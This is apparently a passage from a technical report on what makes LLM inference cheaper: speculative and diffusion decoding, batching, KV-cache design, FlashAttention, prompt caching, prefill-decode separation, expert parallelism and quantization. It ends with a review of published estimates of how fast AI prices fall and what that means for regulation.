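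Some text is so repetitive that the software needs no draft network. It can find where the last few words appeared earlier in the conversation and guess that the same text will follow them again. Liu and colleagues found that this method beats EAGLE and EAGLE-3 when a model is editing code and most of its output repeats the prompt, sometimes with twice their speed-up. It usually does worse in other cases.

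The fastest systems of 2026 draft a whole block of tokens at once. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) uses a small diffusion model, which fills in many blanks together, to draft up to 16 tokens in one pass. Drafting takes about the same time however long the block is, so the method can use a deeper draft network that predicts tokens more accurately. On a single B200 GPU, DFlash made Qwen3-8B 5.1 times as fast on mathematics problems when handling one request at a time.

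*JetSpec* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest speed-up, at 9.6 times on the same set of mathematics problems and 4.6 times in open-ended chat, with Qwen3 models on H100s. JetSpec also drafts in one pass, but each position in the draft can draw on the ones before it, which makes the branches of the tree more coherent. In its fastest setting, the large model checks 256 guessed tokens at a time and keeps about 11, so it does about 24 times as much arithmetic per finished token as in ordinary decoding. Measured in FLOP, the method with the largest speed-up therefore uses by far the most compute per token in this group.

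Another method drafts the next guesses while the large model is still checking the previous ones. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that this is almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding and 30 per cent faster than the strongest existing speculative methods, with the biggest gains in small batches.

### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

Speculative decoding uses spare computing capacity, and a busy server has less of it. An H100 can process roughly 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. With four guesses per round, a single user needs only five tokens processed, the guesses and the token before them. A hundred users need 500, so the chip needs extra time for the arithmetic, much of it for guesses it will discard.

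Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B show the effect clearly:

| Method and guesses checked per round | Model and task | Chip and software | Speed-up with few requests | Speed-up with many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | H100, vLLM | 1.73 (batch of 1) | 1.21 (128) | Liu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | H100, SGLang | 1.81 (2) | 1.38 (64) | Li and colleagues |
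| EAGLE-3, 21 | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | H100, SGLang | 1.85 (1) | below 1 (64) | Liu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, 10 | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | B200, SGLang | 1.6 (1) | 1.0 (32) | Chen, Liang and Liu |
| EAGLE-3, 60 | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | B200, SGLang | 1.9 (1) | 0.6 (32) | Chen, Liang and Liu |
| DFlash, 10 | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | B200, SGLang | 2.4 (1) | 1.6 (32) | Chen, Liang and Liu |

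A figure below 1 means speculative decoding made the server slower. The number of guesses explains much of the difference between the rows. Sixty guesses help a single user more than ten guesses do, but with 32 users they cut the server's output by 40 per cent. In the test with 21 guesses, the software accepted fewer than one guess in ten.

Other tests found that the method stops being worthwhile at different batch sizes. *AgentSpec* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B as a coding agent in vLLM, another widely used serving program, and found that EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for one request but slower in batches of more than 32. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that even a single guess per round can slow a sufficiently busy server on both the A100 and the RTX 4090, a chip for gaming computers, though the A100 reached that point at a larger batch size. Liu's team, by contrast, still saw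 a gain in batches of 128 with three guesses. There is probably no general break-even point, because it depends on the model, the chip, the task and the number of guesses. Long conversations should raise the break-even batch size, because speculative decoding lets each reading of their large KV caches serve several tokens.

The best response so far is to check fewer guesses when the server is busy. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that DeepSeek uses to serve its V4 models. A small extra component estimates the chance that each guess will pass, and the software uses these estimates and the current load to decide how many guesses to check. In live use, DSpark generated each user's answer 60 to 85 per cent faster than DeepSeek's previous system on the smaller V4-Flash, and 57 to 78 per cent faster on V4-Pro. The previous system already used multi-token prediction,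 so the gain over ordinary decoding would be larger.

DeepSeek measured those gains while holding its servers' total output constant. Users got their answers sooner, but each chip produced the same number of tokens, so the cost per token did not fall. DeepSeek could instead keep each user's speed the same and serve more people with the same chips, which would lower the cost per token. A headline such as "80 per cent faster" doesn't show which option a company has chosen.

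A company can also relax the acceptance rule, as Medusa allows, and keep some guesses that the exact rule would reject. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) tests a newer method of this kind, AdaptiveSpec, on Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics problems, AdaptiveSpec was 2.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding for a single request, and EAGLE-3 was 1.9 times as fast. In batches of 16, the speedups fell to 1.26 and 1.14. The proof above does not apply when the rule is relaxed. The answers may be just as good on average, but a regulator who had tested the original model would have to test it again with the relaxed rule to be sure.

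The largest speed-ups therefore go to people who run a model on their own hardware for their own use, where the batch size is usually one. A big provider already fills its chips with many customers' requests. In larger batches, the methods in the table make a model run 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, which would save the provider perhaps 15 to 40 per cent of its chip time.

### Writing many tokens at once

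Speculative decoding still needs a source of guesses. In Jacobi decoding, the large model improves its own guesses. The software fills the next several positions with arbitrary tokens, and the model reads them all and predicts the token at each position from the tokens currently before it. The software replaces the old tokens with these predictions and repeats the process until the tokens stop changing.

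The first position is correct after one pass because it depends only on the text that was already there. The second is correct after at most two passes, and so on. The method therefore produces the same text that the model would have written by choosing the most probable token each time. It takes at most one pass per token, plus a last one to confirm that nothing changes, and it can take fewer if several positions become correct in the same pass. *CLLMs* (2024) notes that the method uses more FLOP than ordinary decoding because each pass covers the whole block.

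In practice, Jacobi decoding hardly saves any passes, because the model often produces the right words in the wrong places and then overwrites them. *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding* (2024) introduces a method that fixes part of this by saving short runs of these words and reusing them later as guesses. The model checks each guess before the software accepts it. Lookahead decoding needs no draft model or training, and it preserves the output distribution, but its speed-up is fairly small. In one comparison on Vicuna-33B, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speed-ups of 1.46 times for lookahead decoding, 2.22 times for Medusa and 2.81 times for EAGLE.

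Text-diffusion models do not write from left to right. The most common kind starts an answer with every token blank and fills in several on each pass. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) explains that developers train this kind by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all of them, and having the model fill them in.

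Tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together. In Cheng and colleagues' example of why parallel drafts fail, "of course" and "no problem" are both good replies, but a model that picks the two words separately may write "of problem". A speculative system catches such mistakes when the large model checks the draft. A pure diffusion model has no second model to do this, so it has to fill in fewer blanks at a time or accept more errors. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that accuracy on tests of mathematics, science and programming falls as the model writes more tokens per step.

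Google released an open model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. It has 26 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion at a time. Google DeepMind's *Blazing fast inference* gives its speed as over 1,000 tokens per second on one H100. The related Gemma 4 reaches 303 tokens per second with multi-token prediction, according to *Google Unveils DiffusionGemma* (2026). In *DiffusionGemma*, Willison (2026) reports receiving 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from a free service run by NVIDIA. That is about 550 tokens per second including any network delay, roughly half the advertised speed.

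Google DeepMind attributes the gain to moving the bottleneck from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. This suggests that diffusion, like speculative decoding, helps less on a full server, which has little spare arithmetic capacity. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) likewise presents parallel writing mainly as a way to use idle chips at small batch sizes. Its models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, can write in the ordinary way, by diffusion, or by drafting with diffusion and checking the draft in the ordinary way.

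The last of these modes, self-speculation, avoids much of the loss in accuracy. *Large Flow Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design in a 7-billion-parameter model called Lafa, which produced 2.5 times as many tokens per second as a comparable ordinary model, with about the same accuracy. The pure diffusion models in the same test were less accurate than the ordinary one and lost more accuracy at faster settings. Lafa's output exactly matches what the retrained model would produce one token at a time, but it may differ from what the model produced before retraining.

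### Extra training and the legal count

The methods differ a good deal in how far they change a model and how much training they need:

| Method | Does it keep the model's output distribution? | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draft model | Yes | None if a suitable small model exists |
| Copying from earlier text; lookahead decoding | Yes | None |
| Medusa | Yes with the exact rule, no with the relaxed one | Small prediction heads |
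| EAGLE-3, DFlash, JetSpec | Yes | A small draft network, trained on roughly 500,000 to 800,000 examples |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes | Usually part of the model's main training |
| AdaptiveSpec | No | None |
| Text diffusion | No, it requires a different model | A full training run or the conversion of an existing model |
| Self-speculation (Lafa) | Only that of the retrained model | Conversion of an existing model |

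Hu and colleagues say that training a draft model to match its large model often takes fewer than a billion tokens. For a billion-parameter draft model and an 8-billion-parameter large model, a billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, including running the large model over the same text. This is about 0.003 per cent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, far too little for a training threshold to capture.

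Diffusion models are an exception, because their faster inference does show up in the training compute count. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained one model of each kind, and the diffusion model processed its training text at 95.5 per cent of the speed of the ordinary, autoregressive one. But the ordinary model reached its best result after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving after 20,000. The models differed slightly in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but a developer may well have to use more compute in training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

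Converting an existing model could take much less compute than training a new one. A company could stay below the European Commission's one-third compute limit for modifying someone else's model and still make it write several times as fast and give different answers from the version its original developer tested.

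## How do serving systems lower the cost of each answer?

Speculative decoding fills a chip's idle arithmetic units with guesses about one person's answer. A company with many customers can fill them with other people's requests instead. A rented chip costs the same per hour however much text it produces, so

cost per token = hourly cost of the chips / tokens they produce per hour

Much of the work on serving software therefore goes into fitting more requests into each batch.

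### Keeping the batch full

Early serving programs grouped several requests and ran the batch until the last answer was finished. Suppose four answers take 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but the answers use only 1,600. The other 60 per cent of the capacity is wasted, and anyone who sends a request in the meantime has to wait.

In 2022, a system called Orca used continuous batching, which updates the batch after every token so that a finished answer leaves immediately and a waiting request takes its place. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026), Orca's developers reported 36.9 times the throughput of NVIDIA's FasterTransformer software on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with similar delays for users. The gain was that large partly because the older method was inefficient. Continuous batching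 is now standard in serving programs such as vLLM, so a provider that already uses one of them can't get the same gain again.

### Memory and the price of a token

A full batch still has to fit in memory along with its KV cache. In each layer, a language model compares the current token with earlier ones through several "heads", which make separate comparisons in parallel. For each earlier token, the chip stores a key, which it uses in the comparison, and a value, which holds what that token contributes to the result. Hence

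cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 16-bit numbers, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 2.7 GB. The model's 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large.

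The table shows how this would change the price on a server with eight H100 chips, rented at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The weights take up 140 GB of the server's 640 GB of memory, and caches for 8,192-token conversations fill the rest.

| | 8 key-value heads | 64 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per conversation | 2.7 GB | 21.5 GB |
| Conversations in the batch | 186 | 23 |
| Time to read all the memory once | 24 ms | 24 ms |
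| Tokens per second | 7,800 | 970 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $0.57 | $4.57 |

The calculation counts only reading memory, so real costs would be higher. But the server takes the same time per step in both cases, so each token costs eight times as much when the batch is one-eighth the size.

The developer fixes the number of key-value heads in training, and a company that serves the finished model can't change it without retraining. The saving therefore comes from the model's design, even though it lowers the cost of serving. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a design that goes further, multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values before storing them. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, put the cache for 8,192 tokens of DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 500 MB in 8-bit numbers. Llama 3 70B would need 1.3 GB at the same precision, although it has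 only about a tenth as many parameters.

Serving software can still stop memory from going to waste. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OPT-13B, an older model that needs 800 KB of cache per token. On a 40 GB A100, the model's weights left 12 GB for caches. Serving programs at the time reserved an unbroken stretch of memory for each request, sized for the longest answer the model could give (2,048 tokens, or 1.6 GB), so about seven requests filled the chip even if most answers were short. In the team's tests of such programs, only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory held tokens.

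The serving program vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens. It can put a block anywhere in memory and adds new ones only as the answer grows, so a request wastes less than one block. The idea comes from how operating systems divide memory into pages. vLLM served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems, with similar delays. It gained much less on a 175-billion-parameter model with short conversations, because that server had memory to spare and was limited by computing speed instead.

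Those gains are measured against software from 2023. In 2025, vLLM's developers reported up to 1.7 times more throughput from a new version, which also spent less time on scheduling.

### FlashAttention

When a model reads a prompt, each attention head compares every token with all the earlier ones. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the full table of scores has 67 million entries, or 134 MB in 16-bit numbers, for each head in each layer. Older software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and read it back for the next step. FlashAttention splits the work into tiles small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it gets the same result, apart from rounding, without storing the whole table.

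Each new version of FlashAttention has been tuned to the latest chip. Sisodia cites a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times for FlashAttention-3 over its predecessor on the H100 in 2024. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of the units that calculate exponentials, which attention also needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that FlashAttention-4 avoids this bottleneck by approximating the exponentials with simpler arithmetic on faster units.

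The latest improvement is much smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3 per cent over FlashAttention-4 on the B200. That average includes the backward pass, which only training uses. The new version was 1.5 per cent slower in the forward pass where each token draws only on earlier ones, as in an ordinary language model. There may be little left to gain here until the chips change again.

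### Reusing work on shared prompts

The cache for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests start with the same text, the server can calculate the cache for that part once and use it for both. Kwon and colleagues tested this on translation requests that began with the same instructions and examples. Their system had 1.7 times the throughput of their best version of Orca when the shared opening was 80 tokens long, and 3.6 times when it was 341 tokens long.

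An AI agent fixing a program calls the model again after every command it runs, and each time it sends the whole history plus a little new output. In *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*, Qiao, Le and colleagues studied 610 coding sessions with a median of 33 calls each. Over a typical session, the text grew from 12,000 to 80,000 tokens, and the agents sent 131 tokens for each one the model wrote.

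One server's memory can't hold many histories of this length, and an agent's next call may go to a different server. Qiao and colleagues therefore had the servers share one pool of caches. On 12 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, the share of input that the servers could reuse rose from 1.7 to 92.2 per cent, and throughput rose 3.8-fold. The baseline reused only the standard instructions at the start of each session, so a provider that already kept some histories in memory would gain less.

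Other tests found that the benefit depends on how busy the server is. LMCache (2026), a project that makes caching software, tested coding agents on AMD's MI300X. With few users, keeping caches in the chip's own memory worked best. With 32 users and histories of 100,000 tokens, moving some caches out of that memory let the server handle 2.3 times as many requests. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that a similar method, which moves caches to the memory of the server's ordinary processor, raised output by 82 per cent.

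Reusing a prompt reduces FLOP as well as cost, because the chip skips most of the prefill. Batching leaves the FLOP per token unchanged, and speculative decoding raises it. A regulator who tracked inference in FLOP would therefore see no consistent change in the count, even though all three methods make answers cheaper.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share a chip. On the eight H100s in the table above, reading an 8,192-token prompt takes at least 143 milliseconds of arithmetic, enough time to add six tokens to every other user's answer. A serving system can reduce this interference by cutting the prompt into chunks and processing them between decode steps. It can also read prompts on one group of chips and send the finished caches over the network to another group, which writes the answers.

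Two systems from 2024, Splitwise and DistServe, process prompts and generate answers on separate GPUs. The Splitwise paper reported 1.4 times the throughput at 20 per cent lower cost, and the DistServe paper reported serving up to 7.4 times as many requests within set limits on delay. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls the approach the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users.

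However, Sisodia points out that, according to vLLM's own documentation, separation doesn't in itself increase throughput. Its direct benefit is steadier delays. Separation can lower costs if a provider had been keeping batches small to limit delays for users, or if the provider can now tune each group of chips for its own job, but it can also raise them. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write long answers to short prompts, with one worker for each phase. Performance got worse because the prefill worker was mostly idle while the decode worker couldn't keep up. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) instead found too little prefill capacity in its tests, where separated systems couldn't read prompts as fast as a system that used all its chips for both phases.

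The right division of machines between the two groups depends on traffic, which changes during the day. According to *Crossflow* (2026), providers leave spare capacity in both groups because moving a machine from one to the other is awkward. Still, separation did better in Patel and colleagues' February 2026 benchmarks of large models on NVIDIA chips. With DeepSeek-R1, a separated system produced more tokens per chip than a shared one at almost every speed they tested.

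### Spreading the experts

Mixture-of-experts models make batching harder. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them, so in a batch of 256 tokens the average expert processes only eight tokens. The chip has to read that expert's weights from memory to process those few tokens.

Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. On an eight-chip server, each chip holds 32 experts per layer. If a provider spreads one copy of the model over 64 chips, each holds four, which leaves more memory for caches. Requests from all 64 chips also pass through the same set of experts, so each time a chip reads an expert's weights, it uses them to process about eight times as many tokens.

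Placing different experts on different chips creates a great deal of traffic between the chips, since each token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. The chip with the most popular experts can also keep the others waiting, so providers store copies of those experts on other chips. Splitting every expert evenly across the chips works better when there are only a few requests at a time.

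LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes tests on 96 H100 chips. Compared with splitting the model across groups of 16 chips, the new system generated 5.2 times as many tokens per second and processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast. The SGLang team, which built the system, attributes the faster generation largely to batches four times as large. Only a provider with dozens of linked chips and enough customers to keep them busy can use this method, whereas speculative decoding helps most when someone runs a model alone.

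### Fewer bits per number

An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantization software usually divides a model's weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale and rounds each weight to the nearest available value. The weights then take up less memory, so they are faster to read and leave more room for caches.

Llama 3 70B doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100 at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the weights take 70 GB and leave room for three conversations of 8,192 tokens. At 4 bits, they take 35 GB and leave room for 16 such conversations. The chip takes about 23 milliseconds to read its full memory in either case, so halving the weights' size yields about five times as many tokens per second.

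The effect of compression on accuracy seems small but is hard to measure. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They warn that the test is too easy to reveal much, and that developers often calibrate their compressed models on popular tests like this one. Users may therefore notice a loss of accuracy that doesn't appear in the scores.

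Quantization is a serving-side gain when a hosting company rounds a finished model's weights, and a model-side gain when the developer trains the model to work with rounded weights. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) notes that DeepSeek released V4-Pro with its experts already in 4 bits and its attention layers in 8, so most of the saving comes from the developer, whoever serves the model. The saving also depends on the chip, because Blackwell can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers and the H100 can't.

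For legal purposes, it would help to ask who did the rounding and when. If the developer did it before testing, the tests cover the model that customers use, but if a hosting company did it later, the tests cover a slightly different one.

### DeepSeek's figures

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published a rare account of what it costs to run a popular AI service, covering 24 hours of traffic to its V3 and R1 models. It served them on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, using expert parallelism across many servers, separate machines for prefill and decode, and caches for repeated prompts. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's traffic figures. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) puts the total cost at $87,072, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That implies an average of 1,814 chips in use.

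| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second for each eight-chip server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Implied cost per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| R1's price per million tokens | $0.14 if cached, otherwise $0.55 | $2.19 |

Dividing a server's $16 hourly rent by its hourly output gives the implied costs. Multiplying these by the day's traffic gives about $87,100, almost exactly DeepSeek's total. The input was so cheap partly because the servers could reuse stored caches for 56 per cent of it.

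If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, its revenue that day would have been $562,027, which is 545 per cent more than the cost of the chips. Its actual revenue was lower, partly because V3 was cheaper (DeepSeek AI Insights, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, 2025). The calculation also excludes the costs of staff and training. Even so, R1's output tokens were priced at about seven times the cost of the chips used to produce them, so DeepSeek could have cut the price substantially without making its software faster.

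In exchange for the low cost, users got slower answers, which arrived at 20 to 22 tokens per second on average. At that rate, each decode chip must have been working on nearly 90 answers at once.

Much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the model rather than the serving software. By the method used for the first table, Llama 3 70B would cost at least $0.35 per million output tokens if conversations averaged about 5,000 tokens, as DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek's actual cost was lower than that, even though its model is almost ten times as large. Before training, DeepSeek had designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and to compress its cache, which left room for large batches.

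Two months later, LMSYS reported a lower cost of $0.20 per million output tokens for the same model on H100s. This figure appears to leave out the cost of processing prompts, since it matches the cost of a $16-an-hour server generating 22,300 tokens per second. The team also tested the two phases separately, under a constant full load. DeepSeek's $0.30 is a better guide to the cost of a real service, where demand rises and falls.

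### Why the gains do not multiply

Orca reported a 37-fold gain over FasterTransformer, and Kwon and colleagues reported a two- to fourfold gain for vLLM over Orca. Multiplied together, these would make vLLM 74 to 148 times as fast as FasterTransformer. When Kwon and colleagues compared the two directly, the largest gain they found was 22-fold. They used different models and requests from those in the Orca paper, and wrote their own scheduler for FasterTransformer because it didn't have one. Most published speed-ups can't be reliably combined, because each team chooses its own model, chip, traffic and baseline.

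Even under identical conditions, some methods use the same spare arithmetic capacity. With 186 long conversations, the eight H100s in the first table spend about 3 of every 24 milliseconds on arithmetic, which leaves plenty of capacity for speculative decoding. If the conversations were only 1,000 tokens long, about 1,500 would fit, and their arithmetic would take roughly 27 milliseconds, longer than reading the memory. Batching would then use all the spare capacity, so checking extra guesses would slow the server down. In mixture-of-experts models, Patel and colleagues explain, checking guessed tokens may also require the chip to read experts it wouldn't otherwise need.

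A method that speeds up one part of the work leaves the rest as slow as before. If attention takes a fifth of the time needed to read a prompt, doubling its speed makes reading the prompt only 1.11 times as fast. In Qiao and colleagues' test, sharing caches cut the input that the servers had to process by a factor of about 12, but throughput rose only 3.8-fold because the chips still had to generate the answers.

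Some methods interfere with each other. Storing the cache in scattered blocks saves memory but makes it slower to read. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that scattered storage made the prefill stage of attention up to 37 per cent slower in FlashAttention-2. On AMD's MI355X, Patel and colleagues got good results from 4-bit weights on a single server and from separating prefill and decode with 8-bit weights, but poor results from combining 4-bit weights with separation. They attribute the poor results to immature software.

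As with DeepSeek's DSpark, the measured gain depends on whether a provider speeds up each user's answers or serves more people. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 on B200s costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second for each user, and about $4 at 125. On the same chips, answers that are 2.5 times as fast therefore cost about seven times as much. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly offered 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price.

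This trade-off can produce very large savings at high speeds. At 150 tokens per second for each user, multi-token prediction cut the cost of running R1 on NVIDIA's GB300 from $2.35 per million tokens to $0.11, a factor of 21. Ordinary decoding at that speed probably leaves room for very few users per chip, so any method that lets the chip serve more users yields a large gain. The gain would be much smaller for a slower service with large batches.

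A more reliable method is to measure a whole system before and after its software changes, with the model, chip and speed for each user held constant. Shan and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B200s running vLLM. At 50 tokens per second for each user, software changes alone raised output per megawatt about 1.7-fold, from about 300,000 tokens per second on the day of the model's release to nearly 500,000 six weeks later. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than 100-fold in about a month, but the first version had given each user only one or two tokens per second because much of the chip's software didn't yet work properly.

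## How large have the gains been, and how much came from serving methods?

Companies rarely publish what a token costs them to produce, so most evidence on the falling cost of AI comes from price lists. The price of getting a task done depends on several things at once:

price per task = tokens used × chip cost per token × markup

Better serving software lowers only the middle term, the cost of generating each token. Cheaper chips and new models that need less computation per token lower it too. A new model may also reach the answer in fewer tokens, and competition can shrink the markup. Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper usually combine all of these, so serving methods account for only part of each figure.

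### The price of a fixed test score

Researchers usually choose a score on a standard test, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measure how fast the price falls. The research group Epoch AI did this in March 2025 and found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score chosen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put the factor at 5 to 10. Epoch AI's later estimate, by Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is 13. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the prices of thousands of models for their quality and got a factor of about 2.

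| Source | What it prices | Which models | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A million tokens | The cheapest at or above a score, leaving out reasoning models | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of a test | Those that beat earlier models on price or score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | A test question | The cheapest at a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
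| Zhu | A token, adjusted for quality | All those with posted prices | 2025 to 2026 | 2.1 times |

Epoch AI extrapolated the 900-fold yearly price decline from seven months of prices for models that matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and in December Microsoft's Phi 4 reached the same score for $0.12, about 63 times less. Epoch AI fitted a line through these two prices and two others in between, then expressed the decline as a yearly rate. The four prices belong to four different models, so the line doesn't measure how much cheaper any one model became to run.

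Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They count all the tokens a model uses on a test, which matters because reasoning models produce many. They leave out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. And they include almost ten times as many models for each test.

The number of models looks like the best explanation. Epoch AI compared the cost of whole test runs with the price per token, and the largest gap it found was between a fall of 200 times a year and one of 400 times a year. That gap is far too small to account for the difference, though Epoch's data had no reasoning models. Epoch's median also rose from 50 to 200 times a year when it dropped data from before 2024, so leaving out the slower early years should have raised the later estimate.

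How fast prices fall also depends on how recently models first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first, but only 4.7 times a year two years later. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of 31 times a year among models with the highest scores and 1.7 times among those with the lowest. An average therefore depends on how many recent scores it includes, and also on the subject. Roodman and Bye's figure is 16 to 19 times a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind their summary, measures the 13-fold trend from 2023.

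Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a given level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. Pricing decisions can change these figures a lot. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. This fivefold fall came without a new model, and probably has more to do with pressure on prices than with a sudden matching gain in efficiency. The same article attributes part of the year's decline to customers moving to cheaper and simpler models.

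Tracking only the cheapest model also builds in some decline. If prices moved at random around a flat average, the lowest price so far would still drop from time to time, and it could never rise. Zhu avoids this by using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, which is probably one reason Zhu's result is much lower. However, some of the models may have been trained on test questions, and excluding the suspect tests changed Zhu's annual rate by two-thirds of its original size, even though the ranking of the models barely changed.

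For AI policy, the cheapest model is usually the right one to track, because someone who wants an ability will look for the least expensive way to get it. Zhu's approach would be better for a statistical agency measuring what customers typically pay.

### Removing margins and cheaper chips

Gundlach and colleagues went further than the others in separating the causes. They collected archived price lists from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and took the lowest price on offer for each model. They then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used in a test, and fitted this equation to the results:

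log(price of the test run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where each extra point is harder to gain. The key coefficient, β₂, measures how fast the price changes among models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67 per year, which means the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3).

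That result comes from the researchers' "Pareto sample", which leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. They reason that a sensible customer wouldn't choose it. They also used AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix.

To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Finally, they divided the result by the rate at which chips were getting cheaper.

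| Test and sample | All models | Open models | Open models, after removing cheaper chips (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto sample | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| GPQA Diamond, every model | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) |
| AIME, Pareto sample | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| AIME, every model | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

The paper's main finding comes from the two Pareto rows: the price of a given level of performance falls about threefold a year for reasons other than margins and chips. SWE-bench Verified can't confirm this, because the data include almost no open models. Even with closed models, the estimate for that test is 4.7 with an interval from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

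Restricting the sample to open models probably doesn't isolate the effect of margins, though it is a sensible way to deal with them. A company charges the same price per token for science and mathematics questions, so changes in markup should affect both tests similarly. Yet the price for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as the price for open models on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as fast on AIME. Some of the difference on AIME may reflect closed models becoming more efficient at mathematics, which this method would count as lower margins.

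Open models can also be priced well above their costs. DeepSeek's own price for R1, an open model, was about seven times the cost of the chips that ran it. Using the cheapest host for each model should reduce this problem, but a host can also charge less than its costs to win customers. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, similarly pointed out that many AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices.

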